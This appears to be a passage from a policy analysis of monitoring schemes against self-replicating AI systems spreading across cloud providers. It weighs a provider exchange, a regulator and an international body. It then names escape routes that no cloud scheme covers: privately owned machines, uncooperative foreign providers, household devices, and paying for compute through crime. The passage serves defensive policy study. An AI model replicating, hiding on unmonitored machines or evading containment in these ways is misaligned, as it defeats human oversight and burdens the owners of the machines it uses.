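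A regulator, unlike a voluntary exchange, could require reluctant providers to take part. Seferis and Fist consider this mainly a political problem, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that providers could start without waiting for one. A regulator would also bring back the constitutional objection to searches on the government's behalf, and foreign customers might object to a US agency holding records of their computing. Limiting the duty to confirmed replicas and very large transfers would partly answer both objections and keep costs down for small providers.

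Bollinger and colleagues propose a third arrangement, an international monitoring body made up of cooperating organisations. No single country would control it, and it would be independent of the leading AI developers. It would start with public sources and get confidential data through government AI safety institutes. They think charitable money could pay for it now, and they rank steady funding from outside the industry above every other institutional reform.

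The strongest argument for the proposal is that the monitoring body would be independent, since a customer might prefer to have its records examined by a body that doesn't compete with it. But Bollinger and colleagues accept that the body would need reporting duties, audit rights or data-sharing agreements to see private cloud logs, bills and flow records. The organisations involved also have no common data formats or agreed list of warning signs. Even in deepfake detection, a more established field, one interviewee described the expert teams as "hanging on by a thread".

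Investigations based on public sources are also slow, taking hours to weeks, so Bollinger and colleagues want AI to do the first sorting and people to judge what it flags. Even with that help, an international body would probably be too slow to contain a replica. It would be better suited to studying confirmed cases and checking whether the providers' own exchange was working.

The exchange looks like the best place to start because it can act within hours and needs no new institution. But by itself it would do nothing about companies that ignore its warnings, and judging by the growth model, those companies would largely determine whether the system kept spreading.

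### What no cloud scheme would cover

Even if every cloud provider took part, a system could still use machines that other companies, universities and individuals own. If these made up 10% of the machines it could reach, and nobody removed replicas from them, the population in the growth model would double every 14 days. Owners have reason to look for intruders, since a replica slows their work and adds to their electricity bill, but many have no security staff.

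Some governments may also refuse to cooperate. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that attempts to control AI, from chip export rules to kill switches, are "all futile", partly because most apply only within one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. Cloud monitoring would have both gaps, but "futile" is too strong if the aim is to slow a system down. In the growth model, 80% coverage reduced the number of replicas after a month from 3.3 million to 20.

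A safe haven abroad would also have a limited number of chips. If an uncooperative provider had 10,000 H100s, it could host at most 5,000 two-chip replicas, and the model's steady growth would end there. Together, the replicas would owe $600,000 to $960,000 a day in rent. Hyperdimensional calls the cost of computing the only natural limit on how far such agents can multiply, and predicts that many of them will turn to crime to pay for it. Other countries could make that harder by investigating the payments and blocking the provider's traffic, though a block would also hurt its honest customers.

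Household devices are also outside any cloud monitoring scheme. They would add little computing power, as Anthropic's study of television boxes found, but there are very many of them and their owners rarely check them. A system that persisted on these devices could return to the cloud after providers had removed every replica they knew of, so providers would have to keep looking for it.
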